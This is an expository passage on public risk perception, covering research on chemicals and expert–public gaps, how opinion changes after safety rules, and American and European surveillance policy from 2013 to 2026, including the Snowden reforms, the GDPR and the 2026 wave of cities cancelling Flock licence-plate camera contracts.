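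Sokolowska and Rey also found that people who thought an activity beneficial tended strongly to think it safe. Many dangerous things are useful, however, and the 2016 study had found no such link when it compared the average scores of two separate groups. An experiment by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others in 2000 suggests why individuals link benefit with safety. When told that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits, with no mention of its risks, many people rated the risks as lower. People seem to judge both benefit and risk from their overall feeling about a product. If so, Kettering's choice of the name "Ethyl", and advertisements that praised the fuel without mentioning lead, could have made it seem safer as well as more attractive.

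### Where experts and the public part company

Slovic's group also gave the 30 items to 15 specialists in risk assessment. The specialists ranked nuclear power 20th, while both the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked it first. The specialists' judgements closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) describes a similar split over radiation. The public worries most about nuclear power and its waste, while most experts see more danger in medical X-rays and radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. Because radon occurs naturally, there is no company for people to distrust and no event, such as an application to build a plant, to draw their attention to it.

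The public isn't necessarily wrong in such cases, because people may be judging something other than how many died last year, such as whether an accident could kill thousands at once or whether the people at risk had any choice. Fifteen experts is also a very small sample. When the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine comparisons in 2001, they found little good evidence that experts judge risk in a fundamentally different way from the public.

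Clear mistakes are easiest to find in judgements about chemicals, because researchers can check answers against the basic principle of toxicology that the dose makes the poison. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) used data from 1988 to compare the answers of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with those of 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The researchers later asked larger groups some of the same questions, including more than 3,000 people across the United States.

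The public largely treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous and paid little attention to the amount. Exposure to a trace of a carcinogen, a substance that can cause cancer, is unlikely to lead to cancer. Fewer than half of the Portland residents and fewer than a quarter of the national sample recognised this. According to a shorter account by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, which Kraus published under the surname Neil, 40% said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in daily life. The researchers suspected that many people think of carcinogens as similar to germs, and believe any contact can pass on the disease.

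They also asked about a chemical that carried a one in ten million lifetime risk of cancer, and 30% of respondents did not agree that this was too small to worry about. If all of the roughly 250 million Americans of the time had faced that risk, it would have caused about 25 cancers over their lifetimes, while roughly a third of Americans develop cancer from all causes. A government that spends money on preventing those 25 cases has less to spend on other hazards, such as lead paint.

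People were much more relaxed about prescription drugs, although drugs are designed to act strongly on the body and can do serious harm. They understood that an overdose of medicine is dangerous but did not apply the same thinking to other chemicals. The German and American women who took thalidomide seem to have shared this trust in medicines. The survey also described birth defects in a region where farmers had used pesticides, and laypeople tended to blame the pesticides because the defects came after their use. Karl Beck had reasoned similarly about nuclear fallout in 1958.

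The public underestimated the risk of leaded petrol but can overestimate the risk of a trace of pesticide on an apple. This is the strongest evidence against waiting for public alarm before regulating, since alarm depends more on the word "chemical" than on the dose. But avoiding anything toxic is more reasonable when nobody discloses the dose. Sofa labels did not tell families that the foam contained 400 grams of chlorinated Tris, and without that number even a toxicologist could not have told them whether to worry.

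Toxicologists were as divided as the public about whether animal tests can predict effects on people, although regulators rely heavily on such tests. Those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did. Neil and colleagues report that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than others in animal tests in general, but tended to be less confident once a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer. They may have had good scientific reasons, but an outsider could fairly suspect that their employers' interests influenced them. *Intuitive Toxicology II* describes the team's repeat of the survey in Canada, where the public was again insensitive to dose.

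People who cannot check the science have to decide whom to trust. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich linked people's trust in the competence of authorities to how they saw the risks and benefits of a hazard, and *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) builds on their work. Public calm is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect trust in authorities rather than knowledge of the hazard. Most Americans were calm about leaded petrol in 1950, but they were relying on the Public Health Service, which was relying on Kehoe.

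### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Many scientists and officials have concluded from surveys like these that the public needs more education. Critics call this the deficit model, because it attributes public distrust of experts to a lack of knowledge. The British sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. He then made the best-known case against the model, in work including *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

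In early May 1986 rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident down on the Cumbrian hills, and sheep ate it with the grass. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly, so ministers announced that the ban would last three weeks. They then extended it indefinitely, and restrictions on the last British farms ended only in 2012.

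The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils. Clay holds on to caesium, so little of it gets into the grass after the first weeks. Hill soils in Cumbria are acid and peaty and hold caesium loosely, so plants kept taking it up and sheep kept eating it. Officials had not asked the farmers, who did not know the chemistry but knew that the hills differed from the lowlands and from one another.

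Other advice failed for similar reasons. Officials suggested grazing the sheep in the valleys, where there was less caesium, but farmers needed that grass for winter. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep in on plots where they had spread a mineral that binds caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned in, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later gave up the experiment.

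The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast where a fire broke out in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Officials insisted that the isotope pattern showed it came from Chernobyl. Wynne reports that scientists later attributed about half of the caesium in the area to other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. Farmers remembered how little the authorities had told them about that fire, which gave them some reason for distrust besides ignorance.

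Surveys support Wynne's doubts about the deficit model. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined almost 200 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only very slightly more favourable to it. If lack of knowledge were the main cause of distrust, the link would be much stronger.

Wynne's evidence comes from interviews with farmers in one district. As the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out in 2002, these farmers were specialists in hill sheep who had no qualifications. Their knowledge helped officials manage the problem, but nobody could have detected caesium in a lamb without instruments. Pat Sparrow, the Sydney midwife who noticed the link with thalidomide, and the Deepwater men who named their building after the hallucinations workers had there also had this kind of working knowledge. A motorist breathing exhaust in 1950 had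 no comparable knowledge. Wynne's case is therefore a stronger reason for officials to consult people who work closely with a hazard before deciding than to wait until the whole public understands it.

### Attention, disasters and laws

Rational ignorance suggests that the public will pay attention only while the news makes it easy. Downs returned to the subject in 1972 in *Up and Down with Ecology*, which described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Their interest fades when they discover that a solution would be expensive or would require many of them to give something up. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time.

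Anthony Downs expected public interest to rise and then fade when a problem harms a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit most people and stops being exciting. Leaded petrol fits all three conditions. The deaths at Bayway frightened New Yorkers in October 1924, but newspaper coverage had fallen sharply by the time sales resumed in 1926. However, Downs set no timetable for this cycle, so almost any story can fit it, and public interest in smoking lasted for decades.

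Downs's more useful point is that agencies and laws created in the enthusiastic phase often outlast public interest. In 1926 the alarm over leaded petrol left a voluntary limit and a label, and the industry's own laboratory did the research. The alarm over thalidomide gave the FDA new powers that it could use against hazards not yet known. Both periods of alarm were short, so the difference in what they left behind mattered more than how long people stayed interested.

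In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor provoke strong concern. They argued that news organisations, campaigners, officials and friends pass on signals about a hazard, and that each can strengthen or weaken them. The theory also covers risks that people hear too little about. The *New York World* strengthened the signal about lead in 1925, and the headline announcing no peril to the public weakened it. Because the theory can describe any outcome afterwards, it is of little use for predicting which hazard people will notice next.

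In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin argue that a tragedy does not produce a law by itself. They examined the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and the American drug law of 1938. Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933, but it had stalled for years. The deaths helped to get it through Congress and prompted legislators to add the safety rule that Frances Kelsey later enforced. Carpenter and Sin argue that FDA officials and campaigners, including women's organisations, still had to persuade legislators that the deaths came from a gap in the law and that their bill would fill it.

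Disasters that don't lead to new laws are easy to forget. In 1930 a poisonous additive in Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that many Americans drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of people. Congress passed no drug law in response, but it did pass one after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed just over 100 people in 1937. Many of the Jamaica ginger victims were poor men whom the public blamed for drinking, while many of those killed by the elixir were children whose doctors had prescribed it.

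The economist Matthew Kahn tested the idea statistically in 2007 by comparing votes in Congress before and after five environmental disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Liberal members from the north-east became more likely than the average member to vote for environmental bills. Disasters therefore seem to help such bills mainly where some legislators are already sympathetic, and a bill already written, as in 1938 and 1962, gives them something to vote for. However, five disasters and one legislature are a small sample, and the legislators who set the agenda may matter more than the votes.

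Critics of precautionary regulation, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, worry that governments will adopt costly rules to please a frightened public. The chemical survey gives them some support. Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, replies that American regulators have generally reacted to harm instead of anticipating it, as they did with lead and asbestos. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a rare case of strict action against a still theoretical risk. But regulators acted late on lead and asbestos, and a critic could choose other examples. Both sides could be right if public fear produces too many rules about traces of chemicals in food and rational ignorance produces too few about less dramatic hazards.

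### Opinion before and after a rule

The comprehension-first view implies that people will resent a government that acts before they see the point. Several governments have acted against majority opinion, and pollsters recorded the public's response.

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre in January 2006, in a seven-month trial. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. According to Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped design the scheme, only about 36% of residents supported it just before the trial. In the referendum that September, about 53% of those who chose a side voted to keep it, and by 2011 support was around 70%. Many surrounding towns held their own referendums, and most voters there opposed it. New York City began a similar charge in January 2025, and in Siena College polls opposition among the city's voters fell during the first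 few months.

Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it started. Their support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Opinions changed much less among smokers interviewed in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. Living with the ban, rather than a general trend, therefore probably changed the Irish smokers' minds.

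Public support for seat belt laws took longer to grow. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans opposed laws that would fine people for not wearing a belt, and only about 14% wore one. States began to pass such laws that year. By the late 1990s more than four in five Americans supported them, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear a belt. Over such a long period, many other things could also have contributed to these changes, including advertising and safer cars. In Sweden, which made belts compulsory in 1975, Gunilla Fhanér and Monica Hane found that drivers who had started to wear belts because of the law came to view them more favourably.

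These studies weaken the prediction of lasting resentment, but they did not measure whether people understood the risk any better, and the change has several other possible explanations. People adapt to a rule and find it less of a nuisance than they feared. They also prefer whatever arrangement they already have. Someone who wears a seat belt every day may decide that belts are sensible because it is uncomfortable to think otherwise. Eliasson reports that many drivers in Stockholm had cut their car trips without noticing, and that many residents who now supported the charge did not remember having opposed it, so they are unlikely to have changed their minds by studying the evidence.

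The benefits in these cases were also easy to notice. Stockholm's residents saw emptier streets, and Irish drinkers could smell the difference. But people could not feel their blood lead levels fall in the 1980s. When a harm is latent, later support for regulation would have to depend on trust in whoever reports the figures.

Public support for a safety rule does not always grow after it takes effect. Under a federal rule, most new American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress abolished the requirement within about a year. Governments often repeal rules that prove unpopular, so researchers who study long-lasting rules will mostly find rising support.

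People can also get used to the wrong policy. Americans lived contentedly with leaded petrol for 40 years and with TB 117 for almost as long, so contentment after a few years does not prove that a rule is justified. Rising support in polls can reassure a government that citizens will tolerate a rule it made before they understood the reason for it. To learn whether they understand the reason now, pollsters would have to ask a different question, such as what the rule protects people from and how.

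## Surveillance from 2013 to 2026: what people know and who has acted

Pollsters have asked Americans for years what they understand about surveillance, so there is better evidence of public understanding than for lead, thalidomide or flame retardants. Since 2013, governments in the United States and Europe have also restricted surveillance several times, or voted openly to allow it, and the order of events shows whether the public understood surveillance before governments acted.

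### Why surveillance is hard to see

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people to watch, influence or sort them. Governments use it to find criminals and spies. Companies use it mainly to aim advertisements, set prices and judge customers. Government and company surveillance overlap because police can buy or demand companies' data, or rent their cameras.

Most data collection happens without people noticing. A marketing email can contain an invisible image, which the reader's mail program requests from the sender's server when the reader opens the message. The sender logs the request and so knows that somebody has opened the email.

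The conclusions a watcher draws from the data are even harder to see. Suppose a car passes four licence-plate cameras a day. After 30 days the police have 120 photographs with times and places. Each shows only what anyone on the pavement could have seen, but from all of them the police can work out, without the driver being told, where the driver sleeps and works and that the car stops near a cancer clinic every Tuesday.

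Harm from surveillance may come years later, from someone who had no part in collecting the data, such as an insurer, a blackmailer or a police officer looking up an ex-partner. A woman whose former husband keeps turning up where she is may never learn that he has a login to a camera network. Other harms are immediate, such as when police stop a driver because a camera misread a plate, and these are easier for victims to recognise and journalists to report.

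### What Americans know about their data

*How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 adults in May 2023. In the survey, 77% said they had little or no understanding of what the government did with the data it collected about them, and 67% said the same of companies, up from 59% in 2019. The share who said they understood little or nothing about privacy law rose from 63% to 72%.

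Concern was also high, with 81% worried about how companies used their data and 71% about how the government did. Concern about the government had risen from 64% in 2019, almost entirely because Republicans' concern rose from 63% to 77%, while Democrats' stayed level. A Democrat had replaced a Republican as president in between, so part of the rise may come from distrust of the party in power.

Those people were rating their own understanding. In August and September 2022, researchers led by Joseph Turow at the University of Pennsylvania tested 2,014 adult internet users by asking whether each of 17 statements was true or false, or whether they did not know (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023, *Americans Can’t Consent to Companies’ Use of Their Data*). The table gives seven of the statements in shortened form.

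| Statement | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website can collect data on my behaviour even if I don't register | True | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| A company can tell that I opened its email even if I click on nothing | True | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| If a site has a privacy policy, it won't share my data without permission | False | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| An online store may legally charge different prices in different places | True | 38% | 25% | 38% |
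| Some large American cities have banned police use of face recognition | True | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| Federal health privacy law stops health apps selling users' data to marketers | False | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Some social media platforms listen through phones in order to sell advertisements | False | 16% | 44% | 40% |

The researchers gave an F to anyone with nine or fewer correct answers out of 17, and 77% of people failed. One person got 16 right, the highest score. But the grading counts "don't know" as a miss, so the failure rate partly measures how readily people admit ignorance. Respondents averaged a little over six correct answers because they chose "don't know" 41% of the time, while tossing a coin for every statement would give 8.5 on average. It is fairer to leave out the "don't know" responses, and about 63% of the remaining answers were right, which is still poor given that guessing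 would give 50%.

Some of the statements are also closer to legal trivia than to knowledge of a hazard, and one had a debatable answer. The test counted as true the statement that Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, had a policy of not giving recordings to police without the homeowner's permission. But Ring had told a senator that July that it had given police recordings without permission 11 times that year in emergencies.

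Even with these reservations, the answers show that people understood some parts of the problem better than others. Most knew that websites collected data about them, and 80% believed that what companies learned could hurt them. They knew much less about how this happens and what the law already forbids. Many also feared the wrong thing, since far more people believed that platforms eavesdrop through phones than knew that health apps could sell their data.

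Marketers argue that people accept tracking in return for discounts and convenience. Turow's team found that 88% of respondents thought it unfair for a company to collect data without their knowledge in exchange for a discount. But when the researchers described a supermarket offering discounts for personal information, 47% said they would agree. The team attributed this to resignation, which it defined as wanting control over what marketers learn and believing that one has little. By that definition, 74% of all respondents were resigned, as were 81% of those who accepted the offer. Those figures imply that roughly 68% of the people who did not accept it were also resigned, so resignation does not explain very much about who takes the discount.

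Facebook funded the survey with an unrestricted grant, which makes the unflattering result somewhat more credible. Despite their own lack of understanding, 79% of respondents said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information.

Newer surveys have measured concern and suspicion more than knowledge. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 71% expected wider use of AI to make their information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found that 74% of Americans worried about how government handles personal data. According to Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026), 79% wanted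 agencies to tell residents what data they store and why.

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 American citizens, asked what information the government was currently monitoring. About a quarter thought it was monitoring their own phone calls, 29% thought it was monitoring only other people's, 16% thought it was not monitoring calls and 32% were not sure. Almost a third thought the government was tracking their own face in public. In 2016, researchers at Georgetown University estimated that police could use face recognition to search photographs of about half of all American adults, mostly from driving licences. Searching stored photographs is different from tracking people in public, but the estimate suggests that many people who did not think they were being watched were already in a database.

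### The Snowden disclosures

From 2006 a secret American court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started from a suspect's number and could trace its contacts, their contacts and those people's contacts. If everybody calls 100 people and no lists overlap, one suspect leads to just over a million people.

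Some members of Congress knew and objected but could not legally explain why. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, said in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. In March 2013 he publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that it did.

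The public heard about the programme immediately, but most people did not object at first. In a Pew and *Washington Post* poll taken within days of the first reports, 56% called tracking millions of Americans' phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. By January 2014, 53% disapproved of the NSA's data collection. In a later Pew survey, 87% of adults had heard of government surveillance programmes, but only 31% had heard a lot.

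Specialists supplied most of the detailed criticism. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the phone programme was illegal. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The same month President Obama limited analysts to two steps from a suspect, which in the example cuts the number of people reached from about a million to about 10,000. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme.

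Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015, a day after the old provision had expired. The Act left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for those linked to a particular search term. Without the leak there would have been no debate, and without the expiry date Congress might not have acted. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA abandoned it in 2019. The Act did not change a larger programme that collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including many that Americans send them.

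The same leak had a different result in Britain. Snowden's documents showed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic. Ministers asked David Anderson, the lawyer who independently reviewed terrorism legislation, to examine the rules. In 2015 he called them fragmented and obscure and recommended a new law. When Theresa May, the home secretary, presented a draft that November, she disclosed that the security service MI5 had been collecting phone records in bulk for years under a vague clause in a 1984 telecommunications law. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 kept the bulk powers, set them out explicitly and required a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants. It also allowed the government to make internet companies keep, for up to a year, a list of the services each customer had connected to.

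In both countries, officials had approved the surveillance long before the public heard of it, and reform came only after a leak. This counts against the expert-first view, because the judges, ministers and committees who knew about the programmes were the qualified people it relies on. They reviewed the programmes in secret and heard mainly from one side. Once the facts were public, other experts judged them, and few citizens needed to follow the details.

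### Europe's data protection regulation

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, about 16 months before the first Snowden story. The regulation replaced a 1995 directive that member states had applied in different ways. In a 2011 survey for the Commission, 70% of Europeans said they worried that companies would use their data for a new purpose. But no mass campaign had called for this law, and specialists wrote it.

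Companies lobbied hard over the draft General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. Disclosures about NSA surveillance then gave the bill's supporters a new argument, and in March 2014 Parliament backed it by 621 votes to 10. Governments and Parliament agreed the final text in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. A year later, a European Commission survey found that 67% of Europeans had heard of the GDPR, including 36% who knew what it was. Officials acted first here, in response to a widely shared worry, and most people's understanding of the law remained shallow.

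Parts of the regulation work without public understanding. An organisation must assess the risks before it starts high-risk processing, may not freely reuse data for an unrelated purpose, and faces fines of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Other parts depend on the individual. Companies may process data on several legal grounds, but according to Turow and colleagues, they most often invoke consent.

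Midas Nouwens and other researchers examined the pop-ups that British websites used to ask for that consent in 2020. Of the designs from the five leading suppliers on the country's 10,000 most popular sites, only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, taking the "reject all" button off the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points. Answers that depend so much on where a button is placed are weak evidence of what people want. In the United States, 56% of people told Pew that they often or always click "agree" without reading a privacy policy.

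### Cities that vote on police technology

In June 2016 Santa Clara County in California became the first American local government to require a public vote before buying surveillance equipment. The American Civil Liberties Union promoted similar laws elsewhere, and about two dozen cities and counties passed them. A typical ordinance makes the police publish a report on what a device does, what it costs and who can see the data. The public can comment, the council votes, and the police report each year on how they have used the device. This process resembles pre-market approval, with elected councillors as the regulator.

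San Diego is an example of why residents wanted such a law. From 2017 the city installed sensors on more than 3,000 streetlights, which it described mainly as a way to save energy and count traffic, but which also contained cameras. Police began to use the footage in 2018, and many residents learned of it only the next year. Protests followed, and the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020. A relatively small group of residents who had understood this hidden system used the case to win a general oversight ordinance, which the council adopted in 2022.

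In 2023 San Diego's council approved a police plan to put cameras and licence-plate readers on 500 streetlights, against the advice of the city's new privacy board. *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports that the council voted unanimously in November 2026 to shut the plate readers off. Three years of news about plate readers had mattered more than the written warnings of 2023.

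Researchers have found weaknesses in how the reviews work. Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that it focused on what devices collect and paid too little attention to how their software might err or treat groups unequally. New York City passed a weaker law in 2020 that requires the police to publish policies but gives the council no vote. The city's inspector found in 2022 that many policies used general language that revealed little about particular tools.

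Reviewers may also have too little time. In a March letter, the board that oversees Berkeley's police warned that a set of proposals would put plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on a single company's platform (City of Berkeley, 2026). The board had received the main contract on the afternoon of 10 March and could review it only briefly.

In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition, the first such ban in a large American city. The first widely known American case of a wrongful arrest from face recognition came to light only in 2020, after Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because software matched his licence photograph to a blurred picture of a shoplifter. Other cities then passed bans. The councils acted well ahead of general awareness, since the table shows that only 30% of Americans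 knew in 2022 that any large city had passed a ban.

Bans have been hard to keep. New Orleans restricted face recognition, but in 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that its police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned faces. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened their city's ordinance to let police try a new surveillance tool for a year before seeking approval, which suggests that a better-informed public will not always want less surveillance.

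National opinion is also divided on police use of face recognition. In YouGov's June 2026 survey, 43% supported a ban, 35% opposed one and 22% were unsure. But 79% of the same respondents wanted online platforms to notify users when government agencies ask for their data.

### The revolt over licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, supplies cameras that photograph the back of every passing car. Its software reads the plate, compares it with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles and stores the record so police can search it later. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that more than 5,000 police agencies had contracts with the company. In the Pew analysis *What We Know*, Seets (2026) counted more than 100,000 cameras by November.

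The feature that caused the most trouble lets agencies open their cameras to one another, so an officer in one state can search pictures from towns in another. In 2025, officers in Texas looking for a woman who had had an abortion searched cameras as far away as Columbus, Ohio. The Texas sheriff said they were worried about her safety. Residents and councillors who had agreed to cameras for finding stolen cars had mostly not thought about searches like that.

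Some people learned of the surveillance only because a neighbour requested the records. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) describes how Sam Aly, a resident of Pflugerville, Texas, used the state's public records law to obtain the search logs. Hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the town's data for months. The city manager had workers cover the camera lenses, and in August 2026 the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

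Cities had been leaving Flock since 2021, but slowly. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 after learning of unauthorised access to its data, while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras. The same month, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement about finding lost dogs with doorbell cameras, which viewers found sinister. Flock had no part in the advertisement, but Ring ended its partnership with the company, and several cities then suspended or cancelled contracts, according to *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026). The advertisement drew attention to surveillance indirectly, through a vivid story, as the "loony gas" headlines of 1924 had done for leaded petrol.

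Cancellations rose sharply in August. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 90 cities and counties that ended contracts that month and 214 since 2021. Even if each of the 214 represented one police agency, they would make up only about 4% of Flock's customers. Fortune (2026) reports that left-leaning Tempe, Arizona, and the nearby right-leaning town of Cave Creek dropped Flock within three hours of each other.

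Two Republican governors also acted, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August, just before the *Texas Tribune* revealed that one agency had spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. Florida barred all plate readers from state highways three days later. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faced 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data. President Trump, however, has said that he likes the cameras, as TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports.

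In Los Angeles, an inspector general found that in two months the police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles the cameras had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police department announced in July that it would not renew its contract because of terms about who owned the data, though it continued negotiating. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also about contract terms. The AI company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

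The cancellations continued into the winter. Plymouth, the home city of Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who had been wrongly flagged there, cancelled its contract with Flock. The police chief then had to unplug the cameras because the company would not say when it would remove them (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Alexandria, Virginia, switched its cameras off at the end of October, before its council had taken up rules for any future surveillance technology (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*). Columbus will let its contract lapse on 25 December, according to *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026), from Focal News, a small local site.

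Supporters say the cameras help solve crimes, and detectives do use them to trace cars. The evidence that they prevent crime is weaker. In a randomised experiment in Alexandria and neighbouring Fairfax County, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrols with plate readers to some crime hot spots and not to others, and found no reduction in crime. The experiment tested readers on patrol cars, so it does not show how useful a large fixed network is to detectives.

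Polls from late summer are less one-sided than the council votes. Slashdot's *More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers Than Support* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 20,000 people in which 46% opposed the cameras, more than supported them. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 61% had heard of Flock cameras and that a majority opposed police use of them. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026), on a news site for police officers, reports a survey in which 54% opposed plate readers in general but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in eight opposed the technology but wanted to keep existing programmes. Many respondents also said that more safeguards would raise their support.

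Officials bought the cameras before most residents knew what the cameras did. A few residents, reporters and auditors then worked out how the network operated, news of abuses spread, and councils reversed their decisions while about four in ten Americans had still not heard of Flock. Some ordinary people understood enough to change policy, but they were a motivated minority with access to public records, much like the campaigners against lead and flame retardants.

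### Pollution, public health and habituation

Legal scholars have looked for ways to regulate surveillance that require less of individuals, such as treating it as pollution. Hogge (2007), in *Data is the pollution of the information society*, reports a talk in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier used that phrase for the records people leave when they travel, shop or borrow a book. Schneier preferred law to personal caution, and admired European rules against collecting data for one purpose and using it for another.

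Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, uses economics to compare surveillance to pollution. A factory that pours waste into a river harms people downstream who have no say, which economists call an externality. Similarly, Froomkin argues, an organisation that watches a public square gains information while the people who cross it lose privacy. They cannot bargain with the organisation because they do not know what it collects.

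Froomkin's remedy borrows from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires American federal agencies to study the effects of major projects and publish the results before starting them. Anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces would have to publish a privacy impact notice, and opponents could sue if it was incomplete. The requirement would cover companies and even the NSA, but small and harmless projects would be exempt. Bad publicity and the risk of delay would discourage the worst plans, and over time the notices would build up knowledge about privacy harms that legislators could use.

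Froomkin answers the objections that collecting data is a form of free speech, that environmental impact statements are a poor tool and that notices are worthless. What New York's police have published since he wrote strengthens the last objection. But his notices are meant for journalists, campaigners and courts as much as for passers-by, and Pflugerville shows what one determined reader can do with a set of records. Measurement is a harder problem, because chemists can measure a pollutant in a river but there is no agreed unit for lost privacy, so an agency has no clear way to decide how much is too much.

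*Privacy as a Matter of Public Health* (Lev-Aretz and Nielsen, 2024) compares privacy with tobacco, processed food and opioids. In each of those cases, they argue, companies knew more than their customers, harm appeared late and affected only some users, and the industry blamed the damage on personal choice. They see the same pattern in privacy law that expects people to read policies and decide for themselves. They suggest borrowing public health tools, such as safety standards, awareness campaigns, taxes on data and audits of algorithms. As a thought experiment, they also suggest treating privacy violations as an epidemic in their own right.

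This model contains a tension, because public health depends on collecting data about people. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen reply that patients give accurate information only to authorities they trust, so strong privacy protection also helps public health. They add that the parallel does not require bad faith or addiction. The parallel is most persuasive on regulation, where several industries have found personal responsibility a convenient answer. It is least persuasive on harm, because doctors can count deaths from smoking but nobody can produce a comparable figure for data collection.

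The "privacy nicks" argument, introduced in the first section, explains why people might never demand either remedy. A nick is a use of technology that exposes people a little more and carries little immediate risk, such as a doorbell camera or a shop that recognises faces at the till. Severe intrusions, such as a stalker identifying a stranger with a face-search app, cause outrage and sometimes lead to a law, but people barely react to nicks. American courts ask whether a search violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, so as people get used to each nick and expect less privacy, judges become less likely to object to the next one.

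Supporters of this argument also point to cost. Following one car for a month used to take a team of officers, and the expense protected almost everyone without any law. Cheap cameras remove that protection one street at a time, and no single camera seems worth opposing. Supporters want lawmakers to ban some tools and regulate the design of others, rather than rely on consent or on what the public currently tolerates.

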